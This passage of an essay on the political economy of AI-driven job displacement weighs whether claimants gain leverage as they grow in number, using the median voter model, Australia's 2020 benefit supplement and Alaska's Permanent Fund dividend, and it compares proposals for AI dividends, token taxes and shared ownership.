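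Employers created this gap mainly by hiring fewer people rather than dismissing more. Danish firms did the same. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) followed firms that began using AI in 2023. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11% further behind its earlier trend than employment at firms without AI. Firms with fewer than 100 full-time workers accounted for the whole difference.

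It is less clear whether experienced workers are safe. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap for them, but IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) reports that vacancies in exposed occupations in France have weakened at every level of experience. Experienced people who lose their jobs may also struggle to find new ones. According to a Goldman Sachs analysis reported in Infobae's *Los despedidos de trabajos expuestos a la IA tardan un mes más* (2026), Americans who lost jobs exposed to AI took about a month longer than other laid-off workers to find another job, and were about ten percentage points more likely to be out of work a year later.

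None of these studies shows that AI was the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the divergence partly predates generative AI and shrinks when they account for education. In Canada, hiring of young people fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI than in jobs that AI might replace, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when they counted people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one.

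Goldman Sachs attributes 208,000 American job cuts to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026). That is about 60,000 a year, whereas Bruenig counts more than 60 million moves from a job to joblessness in the country each year. Goldman's figure leaves out jobs that employers never advertised, but adding even a high estimate of those would not bring it near a majority of citizens.

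The forecast that most people will lose their leverage is therefore based on what AI may become able to do, not on employment statistics. The statistics can't refute the forecast either, because they would look much the same in the early years of mass displacement as in a world where AI only ever changed a few occupations.

### The case that numbers help

If displacement did reach most people, they would have a majority of the votes, which working-age claimants have never had. *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (Meltzer and Richard, 1981) gives the standard model of how voters would use it. In the model, everyone pays the same share of their earnings in tax, and the government divides the revenue equally. Poorer voters prefer higher taxes, so under majority rule the voter with the median income decides the rate.

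Suppose 80 people in a country of 100 earn nothing and the other 20 earn 500 each. Total income is 10,000, so each percentage point of tax raises 100, or 1 per person if the revenue is shared equally. Each of the 80 gains 1, while each of the 20 pays 5 and gets 1 back. The majority gains from every rise in the tax, and at a rate of 100% everybody would have an income of 100.

Meltzer and Richard's main addition is that people work less when taxes rise, and that voters know this. Suppose each earner's income falls by 5 for every percentage point of tax:

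| Tax rate | Income of each earner before tax | Total revenue | Payment to each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 1,600 | 16 |
| 40% | 300 | 2,400 | 24 |
| 50% | 250 | 2,500 | 25 |
| 60% | 200 | 2,400 | 24 |
| 80% | 100 | 1,600 | 16 |

The majority would now stop at 50%, because a higher rate would reduce its own payment. In general, if *t* is the tax rate, *ȳ* the average income and *y*<sub>d</sub> the income of the deciding voter, she prefers the rate at which

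*ȳ* + *t* × (d*ȳ*/d*t*) = *y*<sub>d</sub>

The left side is how fast the deciding voter's payment grows as the tax rises, and the right side is how fast her tax bill grows. If she has no income, she has no tax bill, so she raises the tax until the payment stops growing. If she instead had a job that paid 60% of the average, she would choose a rate of about 29%, and the payment would be about 20. So in this example, claimants do better when the deciding voter is one of them.

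Meltzer and Richard's model has no machines. A machine doesn't work less when its owner pays more tax, so a majority might be able to set the tax rate well above 50%. The limit would come from owners who moved their machines abroad or stopped building new ones. Strulik added capital to the model and found that voters have more reason to redistribute as capital becomes abundant, because further investment then raises productivity less.

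The evidence for the median voter model is mixed. *On the size of US government* reports that a version fitted to postwar American data came close to predicting total transfers. But *Does the median voter model explain the size of government?* found little support for it in American states between 1979 and 1991, and *Inequality and the size of US state government* (Luo 2021) concludes that state data contradict it. Most people in rich countries earn less than the average, so the simplest version predicts radical redistribution almost everywhere, but *Aaron Director's Law of Public Income Redistribution* points out that such redistribution is rare.

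Voters care about more than their income, and studies of responsiveness suggest governments don't always do what the voter in the middle wants. Meltzer and Richard themselves noticed that some retired people favour redistribution but also want low taxes on capital. A former accountant who lives partly on dividends might vote the same way. But none of these studies covers a place where most voters earned nothing, so they provide little evidence of how such a majority would vote.

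### Professionals as claimants

A majority that included former lawyers, journalists and civil servants would also know how to use its votes. A lawyer who has lost her job can still draft an amendment or find the flaw in a sanction notice. The May 2026 Hindustan Times editorial *Prepare for an AI jobs apocalypse* argues that the office workers whom AI threatens have more political and social influence than factory workers did. Competition from China eliminated perhaps 2 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011, about as many as employers cut in a typical month. Yet anger over those losses helped Donald Trump become president and led to the highest tariffs since the 1930s.

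This precedent is less encouraging for claimants than it seems. Factory workers got tariffs, which were meant to protect jobs, instead of better benefits. Professionals might likewise ask for a law allowing only humans to sign audits or represent clients. That would preserve the leverage of people who still had jobs but do nothing for anyone already claiming. Former professionals' connections would also become less useful over time as their contacts lost their jobs too. For example, a former journalist could get help from an editor she used to work with only while he was still employed.

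### Australia doubles its unemployment benefit

Australia in 2020 is the closest thing to an experiment in what happens when many workers suddenly become claimants. Employment fell by 592,100 in April alone, according to AIHW's *The impacts of COVID-19 on employment and income support in Australia* (2021). Within weeks, the government of Prime Minister Scott Morrison, who had taken Robodebt to cabinet five years earlier, made unemployment benefit easier to claim, suspended the duty to look for work and added a Coronavirus Supplement of $550 a fortnight. The supplement raised the basic rate for a single person from $565.70 to $1,115.70, according to The Australia Institute's *Poverty in the age of coronavirus* (2020).

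Poverty among people in households on the benefit fell from 76% in 2019 to 15% in June 2020. Across the whole population, it fell from 11.8% to 9.9% during a recession. UNSW's *Research shows the harmful effects of removing the Coronavirus Supplement* (2022) describes interviews with 33 recipients, who said the money let them plan for the future for the first time.

The government cut the supplement to $250 a fortnight that September and to $150 in January 2021, SBS reports, and ended it at the end of March. It brought back the job-search rules in stages over the same period. The Australia Institute's *Opportunity lost* estimated that the last cut would push another 155,000 people into poverty. Claimants kept $50 of the original $550 a fortnight as a permanent rise. The Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, called this the first real increase since the early 1990s, apart from small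 adjustments, and noted that it still left the benefit well below the poverty line.

This fits the idea that claimants do better when more people join them. The same politicians who had pursued claimants over false debts doubled claimants' income once hundreds of thousands of other voters needed the benefit. But they also had other reasons to raise it: looking for work made little sense when the government had closed workplaces, and ministers wanted people to stay at home and keep spending. All this happened within a few weeks, so nobody can separate the causes.

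Claimants also never came close to being a majority. Unemployment was 7.4% in June 2020, and a separate wage subsidy kept many other workers formally employed. Most of that subsidy went to middle-income households, so many of them never had to live on unemployment benefit. Many new claimants soon found work again. Those still claiming were mostly the people with the least influence, and their payment fell nearly to its old level.

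### The case that numbers hurt

Australian claimants gained when people with jobs feared they might need the benefit too. That kind of protection requires most people to have jobs. Today's claimants also gain from living in states that still need most of their citizens, even though they themselves do little work and pay little tax.

Workers vote for benefits that they or their relatives may need. They also protect claimants indirectly, because claimants use institutions that the state maintains partly for workers. A government that needs healthy, educated workers will fund hospitals and schools, and will find it awkward to turn away claimants' children, who may be workers themselves in ten years.

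This protection weakens as claimants come to outnumber workers. Suppose a country has 100 adults. Ten live on benefits, and 90 work and pay 10,000 a year each in tax. The claimants have nothing to withhold, but if a third of the workers cared enough to go on a tax strike for them, the strikers could withhold 300,000 a year, or 30,000 for each claimant. Now suppose 90 adults live on benefits and ten work. Even if all ten workers went on strike, they could withhold only 100,000 a year, or about 1,100 for each claimant.

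Workers seldom go on tax strike over other people's benefits, but the same calculation applies to ordinary strikes. The example also assumes that the last ten workers are no more important than the other 80 were. If they were the engineers who kept the power grid running, they could have much more influence than ten other workers would.

If other people's leverage protects claimants today, claimants might be treated worse once everyone had lost it. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about states in general. Governments have done terrible things to their citizens, but because they relied on people, they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs, a limit that AI could remove.

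But AI would also remove the pressure on claimants that, in Piven's view, comes from employers who want cheap workers. Today's claimants live with both the protection and the pressure, so we can't tell from their experience which matters more.

### Wealth and force

A majority also has to get its decisions carried out. In Meltzer and Richard's model, the deciding voter can be a dictator. If one of the 20 people earning 500 made the decision alone, he would choose a tax of zero, because he earns more than average and would lose from any redistribution. The other 80 would get nothing, even though they would still be the majority.

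Concentrated wealth makes it easier for owners to influence the decision. Suppose total income is the same 10,000, but all of it now comes from machines whose output doesn't depend on the tax. At a rate of 50%, everyone receives 50. If 20 people own the machines equally, each loses 200 from the tax and would rather let the others pay for lobbying against it. If one person owns all of them, he loses 4,950. He could spend 1,000 on lobbying and, if that stopped the tax, still be 3,950 better off. The majority would vote for the same rate in both cases but would face a much more determined opponent when there is only one owner.

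Owners could also reduce what a payment buys without changing its amount. The Hindustan Times editorial predicts that AI companies will bid up the price of land and energy. It cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that data centres' share of peak American electricity demand will rise from 4.1% in 2025 to 8.5% in 2027. In Kulveit and colleagues' most extreme scenario, people can no longer afford necessities even though the economy looks rich. A majority living on a fixed payment would have to win an increase every time prices rose.

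Automated policing would weaken the other advantage of numbers, because as a crowd grew, a government could add surveillance software and drones much faster than it could train police officers. But whoever controlled the government would control these machines. As long as a majority could still elect the government, that government could use the same software to find income that owners were hiding from the tax office.

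### Partial or full displacement

Claimants could fare badly if many people lost their jobs but most kept them. Benefits would then cost each worker a lot, and workers could still outvote claimants. Suppose the payment is 40 a week. If 10% of adults claim it and the rest pay for it, each worker pays about 4 a week. If 40% claim it, each worker pays about 27.

Together with pensioners, claimants could form a majority while most working-age voters still had jobs. In a country with 100 voters, 25 of them retired, this would happen once 26 of the 75 working-age voters were out of work, with about two-thirds still employed. But pensioners might not side with claimants, since the two groups would be competing for the same budget and governments have so far treated pensioners as more deserving.

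If automation displaces only part of the workforce, some people can still strike, and some of them will have relatives on benefits. Under full displacement, nearly every voter would want a generous payment, but nobody could back up the demand by refusing to work. How citizens then fared compared with today's claimants would depend almost entirely on whether elections still decided what the government did.

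### Sudden or slow displacement

If AI took millions of jobs within a year, voters would find it hard to blame the people who lost them. Those people would still have savings, professional associations and recent tax records, and politicians would be afraid of them. They might get help as quickly as Australians did in 2020. But the offices delivering it might struggle. Stijn Broecke, an OECD economist, already worries that rapid adoption of AI is straining employment services, according to Asianet Newsable's *OECD Economist Says AI Is Not Eliminating Jobs on a Global Scale*. The help might also be temporary, and unlike most Australians in 2020, the new claimants would have no jobs to return to when it ended.

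The evidence from 2026 looks more like the beginning of a slow decline, if it is the beginning of anything. Brynjolfsson told *The Washington Post* he was worried about a labour market that keeps its total employment while "quietly closing the on-ramp" for young people. When a firm decides not to replace someone who retires, it has no redundancy to announce. Young people who have never worked also have a weaker claim on existing schemes, because some, such as American unemployment insurance, depend on past earnings.

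Suppose half of the people who finished their education each year never found a job, while everyone who already had one kept it until retirement. If working lives last 45 years, only about 11% of working-age people would be affected after ten years, which is not much worse than a bad recession. They would all be young, and young people vote less than older people. It would take 45 years for them to make up half of the working-age population. The Hindustan Times editorial calls for governments to build a safety net before the evidence is conclusive, while the owners of AI are still weak enough to tax. With displacement this slow, those owners would have decades to gain influence before the people without jobs could outvote everyone else.

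## Universal payments and shared ownership as protection

If AI displaces workers slowly, those without jobs will be a minority for decades, and governments could keep treating their payments as benefits for the poor. One way to prevent this is to pay everybody from the start, including people who still have jobs. Another is to give everybody a share of the companies that own the machines.

### The case for paying everyone

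Robodebt and the Dutch affair both began with officials working out how much each person was entitled to. That task would be harder if a benefit went only to people who had lost work to AI, because many of them could not prove the cause. *UBI was already justified* (2026), an essay from the Basic Income Earth Network, argues that paying everyone avoids this problem. With a universal payment, a caseworker also could not decide that someone wasn't trying hard enough. High earners would get the money too and pay it back through income tax. Taking the payment should also carry less shame, because everybody takes it.

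BIEN also expects a universal payment to last longer, because programmes for a visible minority are "easy to cut". The best-known evidence is Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme's *The Paradox of Redistribution and Strategies of Equality* (1998). Using data on 11 rich countries from around 1985, they found that the countries targeting benefits most narrowly at the poor reduced inequality least, because they spent less in total.

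Suppose 20 people in every 100 are poor. Paying each of them 1,000 costs 20,000, and the other 80 help fund the payment through taxes but don't receive it. Paying everyone 1,000 costs 100,000, but all 100 have a reason to defend the payment. The poor come out ahead only if voters agree to the larger budget. If spending stayed at 20,000, a universal payment would give each person 200.

Korpi and Palme's finding supports a UBI less than it first appears to, because the most successful countries in their study, such as Sweden, combined basic benefits with others that rose with earnings. Korpi and Palme thought that equal payments for all would be too small to satisfy the middle class, who would buy private insurance and lose interest in the public scheme. In a highly automated state, few people would have earnings to insure, but the owners of the machines could live on their wealth and would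 have little reason to care about the payment.

Later studies disagree about whether targeting benefits at the poor goes with weaker redistribution. Ive Marx, Lina Salanauskaite and Gerlinde Verbist (2013) found that the link had almost vanished in newer data, and that high-spending countries could target benefits and still redistribute a great deal. Olivier Jacques and Alain Noël (2018) measured universality differently and found that it still went with more redistribution. The political advantage of paying everyone is therefore plausible but not settled.

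Solenoid_Entity raises the main objection to the case for universality, arguing that voters would exclude one unpopular group after another and that existing benefit offices would check who was eligible. Alaska has paid nearly all its residents for more than forty years, long enough to test this prediction.

### Alaska's dividend

In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and similar income into a Permanent Fund. The fund was worth $78 billion in January 2024, according to the Petersburg Pilot's *Application period open for 43rd year of Permanent Fund dividends* (2024). Since 1982 the state has used part of the fund's earnings to pay a yearly dividend to both adults and children. In 2024 about 624,000 people received it, or 84% of the population, according to the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*.

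The legislature's first plan, in 1980, would have paid people more the longer they had lived in Alaska. The US Supreme Court struck it down for denying newcomers equal protection, so everyone who qualifies gets the same amount. But some residents don't qualify. People must apply between January and March each year, and they can be away for more than 180 days only for listed reasons, according to El Cronista's *A major US state will deposit $1,200 into residents' bank accounts* (2026). Creditors can take part or all of the money. El Cronista's *Alaska sends $1,200 payments in October* (2026) adds that people may lose the dividend for a year in which they were sentenced or imprisoned for a felony.

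Solenoid_Entity predicted that criminals would be excluded, and Alaska's rule excluding them has needed correction. In September 2026, the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) announced a process for people whose convictions had been overturned to request the dividends they had missed. Still, Alaska has adopted only a few exclusions in four decades. It has never made recipients look for work or prove that they were poor, and the division that pays them is separate from the state's welfare office.

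The amount has been much less secure. By law it follows a formula, which Justice Winfree (2017), in *Wielechowski v. State*, sets out in three steps. The state takes 21% of the fund's net income over the past five years, sets aside half of that for dividends, and divides it by the number of eligible people:

*D* = 0.5 × 0.21 × *Y* / *N*

Here *Y* is the five-year income and *N* the number of recipients. Under the formula, the total payment in 2016 would have been about $1.36 billion, or more than $2,000 for each of 638,000 people. That total implies a five-year income of roughly $13 billion.

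Oil prices had collapsed by then, and the state had a large deficit. The legislature approved the full sum, but Governor Bill Walker used his power to veto individual budget items and cut it to about $696 million. The legislature met in July and did not override him, so Alaskans got $1,022 each. Walker told the Associated Press (2017) that this was by far his hardest decision as governor, and that he made it to preserve future dividends.

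One serving and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment let the legislature commit the fund's income to dividends permanently, out of the governor's reach. The state supreme court disagreed. Alaska's constitution forbids reserving state revenue for a specific purpose, because its drafters wanted elected politicians to weigh every use of the money each year. The amendment exempted money going into the fund but not money coming out. The court concluded that the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs". The constitution therefore protects the fund's savings, which nobody can spend without another amendment, but not the dividend.

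The formula is still in the statute, but the legislature now sets the dividend in the budget:

| Year | Dividend | Background |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | The last dividend paid in full under the formula |
| 2016 | $1,022 | Walker's veto |
| 2020 | $992 | The lowest amount since 2013 |
| 2022 | $3,284 | High oil prices, and an extra payment for energy costs |
| 2024 | $1,702 | |
| 2025 | $1,000 | The governor had proposed about $3,900 |
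| 2026 | $1,200 | The governor had proposed about $3,600 |

Alaska's 2025 dividend of $1,000 was the smallest ever after adjusting for inflation, according to KTOO's *Hey Alaskans, it's time to file for your PFD* (2026). The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000 but bought more than three times as much.

### Why voters let it shrink

Nearly every voter in Alaska receives the dividend, and voters have tried to restore the full amount. In 2018 Governor Bill Walker dropped out of his re-election race, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising full dividends. The legislature has not paid a full dividend in any of the eight years since.

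The 2026 debate helps explain why. One version of the budget had a dividend of about $3,800, which would have taken nearly $1.5 billion from the state's main savings account. KTOO's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026) reports that three Republicans joined a mostly Democratic majority to remove it. Even the $1,500 the House then approved would have cost about $1 billion, or 15% of the money legislators could spend freely, and the majority also wanted another $148 million for schools. A leading Republican correctly predicted that the figure would only go down. The Senate proposed $1,150, according to KTOO's *Alaska Senate approves $13.9 billion draft state budget and $1,150 payments* (2026), and the final amount was $1,200. The governor had the power to reduce that further but not to raise it.

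Alaskans pay no state income tax, so their government can cover a deficit either by taxing people or by cutting the dividend. If the dividend falls by $1,000, a family of four loses $4,000, which is 10% of an income of $40,000 but only 1% of an income of $400,000. Because everyone receives the same dividend, well-off families have a stake in it too, but they would usually lose more from an income tax, so they have a reason to prefer the cut.

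British pensioners won back most of their heating payments within a year. Alaskans may have found it harder to reverse cuts to their dividend because its size had always varied, which makes a cut hard to distinguish from a bad year, and because few people live on it. Voters would fight harder for a payment they lived on, but it would also take up far more of the budget. A dividend ten times the House's $1,500 would have cost one and a half times all the money that legislators could spend freely.

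### Norway's fund

Norway also saves its oil income in a fund but pays no individual dividend. The fund is worth around $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each inhabitant. Under a guideline parliament adopted in 2001, governments should over time spend only the fund's expected real return, now estimated at 3% a year. The money goes into the general budget and pays for roughly a fifth to a quarter of public spending, including hospitals, schools and pensions.

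Norwegians receive their share of the oil money as public services, so cutting that share would mean cutting services they use. No official can withhold one person's share, but that person also can't spend it on anything the state doesn't provide. The fund hasn't ended conditions on welfare either. Since 2017 municipalities have had to attach activity requirements to social assistance for people under 30, even though the state could easily afford to pay them unconditionally. A state can evidently own great wealth and still treat claimants strictly, at least while most people work.

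### Larger shares for fewer members

When a group divides a fixed sum equally, its members gain by making the group smaller. If they remove a share *r* of the members, everyone else's payment rises by *r* / (1 − *r*), so removing a tenth raises it by about 11%. That adds about $133 a year to a payment of $1,200 and about $11,000 to a payment of $100,000. A payment large enough to live on would give people a much stronger motive to exclude others than Alaska's dividend does.

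Some people think this is what happened in Native American nations with casinos. A 1988 federal law lets these nations pay gambling profits to members in equal shares. David Wilkins and Shelly Hulse Wilkins, in *Dismembered* (2017), count about 80 nations, out of more than 570, that have removed members. The Pechanga Band in southern California, which paid each adult well over $100,000 a year, removed two large families in the mid-2000s. Its leaders said that they were correcting the membership roll and that money had nothing to do with it. But an anthropologist the band had hired concluded that one family's ancestor did belong, and the enrolment committee removed the family anyway.

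Payments may not be the main cause of removals. Most nations that make them have not expelled anyone. The Nooksack in Washington State removed about 300 people after a dispute that began in 2012, although they had no large payments to share out. Family feuds and struggles for control of tribal governments also lead to removals, and the two sides can argue over ancestry rules, some of which originated in federal policy. A proper test would compare how often nations removed members before and after their payments grew, but nobody seems to have published one.

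Federal courts have given little help to the people removed. Since a 1978 Supreme Court ruling, the courts have mostly let the nations decide their own membership. As in Kuwait, those who decide membership can do as much harm as a caseworker.

### AI dividends

Any payment that replaced wages would need a new source of money. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper on taxing AI, cite a formula by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of national income:

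(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

The parameter *ε* measures how much taxable work people give up when taxes rise. If *ε* is 1, labour taxes can raise at most 37.5% of national income when owners of capital receive 40% of it, but only 9% when they receive 90%.

Irwin and colleagues want researchers to study a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI. (Tokens are the fragments of text that language models process.) At a 10% rate, a company would owe the government 10 cents for every dollar it billed customers. The tax would apply where people use the AI rather than where the computers are, so countries that import AI would get some revenue. They have not worked out how to tax people who run models on their own machines. They want legislation passed while governments still have reasons to look after citizens. They cite oil states as a warning, but they are wrong that most Saudis and Omanis live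 in abject poverty. Representative Greg Casar has proposed a token tax in Congress, according to a *New York Times* item on TaxProf Blog.

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, proposed an AI Dividend in April 2026 while running for Congress. It included a token tax. The government would also hold warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. If that price were $500 and the shares rose from $200 to $1,500, the government would gain $1,000 a share. If AI disappointed and the shares stayed below $500, the warrants would be worth nothing. Payments would start when workers left the labour force in large numbers, wages fell in affected sectors, or productivity rose quickly without new jobs. Bores says in *AI Is Moving Fast* that these triggers would respond to "real-world conditions, not political discretion". But somebody would have to judge whether people had stopped working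 because of AI or because they had retired, and legislators could still ignore the triggers, as Alaska's have ignored a much simpler dividend formula since 2016.

Bores argued that AI companies would soon be too rich for anyone to demand a share. Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied in Semafor that it was too early to spend money on job losses that hadn't happened, and that $1,000 a month for every American would cost $3.7 trillion a year. Bores lost his primary in June by 39% to 35%. A group funded by the AI industry spent more than $8 million against him, but Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* notes that groups concerned about AI safety spent more than twice as much to support him, and that his opponent had always been the favourite.

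Senator Bernie Sanders' plan, described in Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026), would require companies with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue to transfer half their equity to a national fund, which would pay Americans a 5% dividend every year. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* puts the value of that stake at $7 trillion. At that value, the dividend would total $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each American. This is close to what Alaska paid in 2025 and would cover less than a tenth of the cost of Bourne's $1,000 a month.

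Liu objects in *Beyond Redistribution* that a basic income leaves decisions about automation with the people who already own the technology, while the state pays for the damage. Paolo Natali argues in The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?* that displaced workers should own the capital that replaced them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed something similar for all adults, through a fund financed by taxes on land and on companies' value. Liu notes that the fund would pay each adult only about $13,500 a year after ten years.

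These arrangements differ in who could stop the money, and in whether that person could single someone out:

| Arrangement | Who could stop one person's money | Who could cut everyone's |
|---|---|---|
| Means-tested benefit | A caseworker, or software | The legislature |
| Alaska's dividend | Officials who check residence and convictions; creditors | Either house of the legislature, or the governor |
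| Bores's AI Dividend | Whichever agency paid it | Congress, or the officials who measured the triggers |
| Token tax alone | Depends on how Congress spent it | Congress |
| Sanders's fund | Whichever agency paid it | Congress, the fund's seven commissioners, or a fall in AI shares |
| Shares that each person owns | Creditors, with a court order | Company boards, by cutting dividends; Congress, by taxing them |

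The president would nominate the fund's commissioners and the Senate would confirm them, so the same politicians could control both the payment and half of the industry. BIEN prefers a fund with legal protection against "election-year raids". In the United States, only a constitutional amendment could fully provide that protection, because one Congress can repeal a law that an earlier one passed.

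Individually owned shares are the hardest for a government to take. The US Constitution requires the government to compensate people for property it seizes, but Alaskans had no claim to the half of their dividend that Walker vetoed. Small owners also have an ally that welfare claimants lack, because large owners rely on the same law and would worry if a government confiscated small holdings.

People can sell their shares, and those who most need cash would sell first. In the early 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many Russians sold theirs for very little, and a small number of buyers ended up with much of the country's industry. A government could forbid sales, but it would need officials to enforce the ban and grant exceptions for emergencies.

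The holdings would also have to be very large. A person needs $500,000 to live on $20,000 a year from a 4% return. Giving that much to 340 million Americans would take $170 trillion, which is close to everything American households owned in 2025. AI might create that much new wealth, but until it did, most people would still need wages or a payment from the state.

Owning shares would not give most people much leverage either. Someone who owned one part in 340 million of the AI industry could not influence it by selling her shares, just as she could not change a government by withholding her vote. Small owners would have to act together, as taxpayers and strikers do, or let a fund manager vote on their behalf.
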